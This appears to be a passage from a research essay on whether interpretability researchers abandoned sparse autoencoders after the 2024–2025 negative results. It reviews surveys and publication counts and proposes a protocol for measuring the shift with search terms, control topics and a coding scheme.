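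The evidence in 2026 was mixed. By June, a reply to Wu and colleagues argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from differences in tasks and baselines. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, a simple method based on activations scored 84.5 and the corresponding SAE method scored 42.3. But the two methods used different layers of the model, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the SAE.

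In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when researchers already know the concept they are looking for. They see a better case for SAEs when researchers want to discover concepts or reuse the same features for many questions. This is close to Nanda's view, although Lamsiyah and colleagues treat SAEs as a promising method and he had moved his team away from them.

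### Did other researchers leave?

Garriga-Alonso writes that the SAE bubble has popped. Interpretability researchers were very excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially 2024, but people now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else. He thinks the DeepMind post was the turning point.

He also thinks the reaction went too far. He argues that SAEs find many understandable concepts and that researchers have several untested ideas for improving them. He admits that SAEs never helped his own research, and says he avoided disappointment because he hadn't followed the hype. But he co-wrote a 2025 paper on how sensitive SAEs are to their settings, so he isn't a complete outsider. His account is useful evidence of what people around him were saying, but he doesn't count papers or researchers.

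Some of the departures he describes had other causes. Lee Sharkey's research group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons to do with how models represent concepts, and moved to breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. An analyst who saw only that the group stopped publishing on SAEs might wrongly attribute this to the failed tests.

Anthropic is harder to classify. In March 2025 its researchers published studies of model circuits that relied on transcoders, a close relative of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a model's activations, whereas a transcoder approximates the step that turns one set of activations into the next. Smith and colleagues, who were pessimistic about both, count transcoders as SAE-based techniques, so by their definition Anthropic stayed with the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues code transcoders separately, as a functional alternative, which means Anthropic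 moved at least partly to another method. No other laboratory seems to have published as clear a statement of its priorities as DeepMind's.

Meanwhile, researchers kept publishing new SAE papers. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) appeared in April 2026, and *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) followed in May with a way to let the number of active features vary between inputs. The July audit opens by calling SAEs the standard way to break neural representations into interpretable features. A description like this is weak evidence about effort, because authors have a reason to present the method they study as important.

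### Leaders leaving and newcomers arriving

Both sides could be right if leading teams left while newcomers and applied researchers took up the method. The best available evidence is the list of studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. They assigned each study a main topic and a year, and the counts below combine three of their topics into one row and leave out the single study from 2023:

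| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Language, text and knowledge | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Studies of speech and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, rose from 1 of 53 in 2025 to 11 of 66 in 2026, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The share of studies about SAE design fell from 23% to 15%. This is consistent with fewer people developing the method, but a change of that size could easily be chance.

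The totals can't show whether SAE research grew. The survey selects studies to compare different approaches, and it warns that its yearly figures aren't a growth curve. It also dates each study by the version it cites, so OpenAI's paper on scaling SAEs, a 2024 preprint, counts towards 2025, when a conference published it. The paper would look like work from after the negative results, although OpenAI finished it before most of them.

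The same publication delay can make researchers seem to be working on SAEs after they have stopped. Nanda co-authored the Matryoshka SAE paper, which ICML published in 2025. Smith and colleagues had already discussed the variant in March, so that publication doesn't mean Nanda was still developing SAEs in the summer.

Papers from applied fields suggest where newcomers might come from. *ESSI* (2026) searches for SAE concepts in a vision model, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses SAEs to study what changes when a language model learns to handle images. The second paper also calls SAEs particularly effective for model diffing, one of the three areas DeepMind's team had planned to explore. So researchers who moved from improving SAEs to model diffing may have kept using them.

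But the work in new fields doesn't have to come from new people. Someone who worked on SAEs for text in 2024 could easily have moved to images by 2026. No one seems to have published an analysis of whether the same people wrote the earlier and the recent SAE papers.

Researchers can also change direction while staying on the same topic. Korznikov had introduced a new SAE design in 2025, and Galichin had used SAEs to look for features involved in reasoning. By February 2026 they were on a team testing whether SAEs beat random baselines. A list of authors would show that they still worked on SAEs, but not that they had moved from developing and using the method to criticising it.

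The growth of interpretability research makes it even harder to tell from a steady flow of new SAE papers whether effort has moved away from SAEs. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in July 2024 to 320 in December 2025 and 801 in July 2026. SAE submissions could have doubled over those two years while their share of the total fell by almost two-thirds.

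Some of this growth came from papers written largely by AI tools. The share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, and these papers contained more AI-generated text than average. Excluding them, submissions still rose from about 130 to 609. The text of the best-rated papers was still mostly human-written, so accepted papers are a safer basis for comparison than submissions.

One leading team cut back its basic SAE research, and enthusiasm probably fell among other specialists, but researchers kept publishing papers on SAEs. This is consistent with newcomers replacing the specialists, but also with most specialists staying and becoming more critical.

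### A protocol for counting the shift

A new count could distinguish these explanations. It should use preprints, dated by their first version, because a general database can miss most of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, found only 23 publications for that phrase in Web of Science in 2024.

 

That is far below the 143 papers that researchers submitted to a single workshop that year.

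**Search terms.** The main search should look in titles and abstracts for "sparse autoencoder", "sparse auto-encoder" and their plurals, and for "dictionary learning" when the abstract also mentions a language model, a transformer or activations. Searching for "SAE" alone would return papers on self-driving cars, because an engineering society with those initials defines the levels of driving automation. Sparse autoencoders go back to at least 2006, so someone should check the results and remove papers that use them for something other than interpreting another model. A separate search for "transcoder" and "crosscoder" would show whether researchers had moved to related methods.

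The main denominator should be all preprints that analyse the internals of neural networks, whether or not they use SAEs. Searches for "mechanistic interpretability", "linear probe", "activation patching", "activation steering" and "circuit" would find most candidates, and a classifier could remove irrelevant ones. A second denominator, all preprints about language models, would help show whether SAE research fell as a share of interpretability research or interpretability as a whole fell as a share of language model research.

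**Control topics.** Probing and steering are poor controls because researchers who leave SAEs may well move there. Model merging, which combines several trained models into one, and text watermarking would be better. Both involve experiments on language models, so they should have benefited from the same boom in language model research and the same AI tools, but SAE researchers have no particular reason to move to them. Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, could be a third control. The analyst should check that the controls were similar to SAE research in size and growth before October 2024, and replace any that weren't.

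The negative results came too close together to separate, so the period from October 2024 to March 2025 should count as one event. The baseline would be October 2023 to September 2024. Papers from April to September 2025 would often come from projects that began earlier, so the main comparison should use October 2025 to September 2026. This covers the same calendar months as the baseline, which keeps conference deadlines from distorting the result. The analyst could repeat the comparison with January and March 2025 as the event dates.

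The baseline unavoidably starts just after SAEs for language models appeared, so the number of papers was probably rising steeply throughout. Simply extending that trend would predict an implausibly high number for 2026. The growth of other methods in their second and third years would be a better reference.

**Coding.** Two readers who can't see the dates should give every SAE paper one main label:

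| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Applies SAEs to answer a question about something else | *ESSI* |
| Repair | Changes how SAEs work or how researchers train them | Stępień and colleagues |
| Critique | Mainly tests whether SAEs, or the usual measures of them, work | Korznikov and colleagues |

Papers that only mention SAEs as background don't count. Lamsiyah and colleagues have published a codebook that separates studies using an existing SAE from those changing its design, which would help with the first two labels. But it has no category for critiques, and it allows several labels per study, so adding up its totals could count a study more than once. A paper that both finds a flaw and fixes it should count as repair, with critique as a secondary label. The readers should also record whether a paper's SAEs interpret text, images or something else.

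Finally, the analyst should divide the authors into two groups. Anyone with at least two SAE papers before October 2024 would count as an established SAE researcher, and everyone else who later publishes one as a newcomer. The competing explanations predict different results, after adjusting for the controls:

| Explanation | SAE papers by established researchers | SAE papers by newcomers |
|---|---|---|
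| Specialists left and newcomers replaced them | fall | rise, mostly use |
| Most specialists stayed but became more critical | steady, with less repair and more critique | steady or rising |
| The field lost interest | fall | fall |
| Researchers switched to relatives of SAEs | fall, while their transcoder and crosscoder papers rise | either |

The same two-paper rule should apply to the control topics to account for ordinary turnover. Papers with authors from both groups can count fractionally.

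The workshop could provide a quick partial check. Its organisers have the submissions, including rejected papers, from the July 2024 edition, which preceded the negative results, and from two later editions. They could count the SAE papers to find their share of submissions in each edition, but the 17-month gap between the first two editions is too long to tell when the share changed.

The forum list on GreaterWrong gives exact posting dates and could supply a second series if somebody also searches the text of untagged posts to find the relevant ones. The two founding papers of 2023 are the obvious choice for tracking citations.

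The survey's 138 studies are a good set for testing the coding rules before anyone collects a full sample. At five minutes per abstract, two readers would need about 23 hours combined. If they often disagreed about what counts as repair and what as critique, they should rewrite the rules before looking at any trend.
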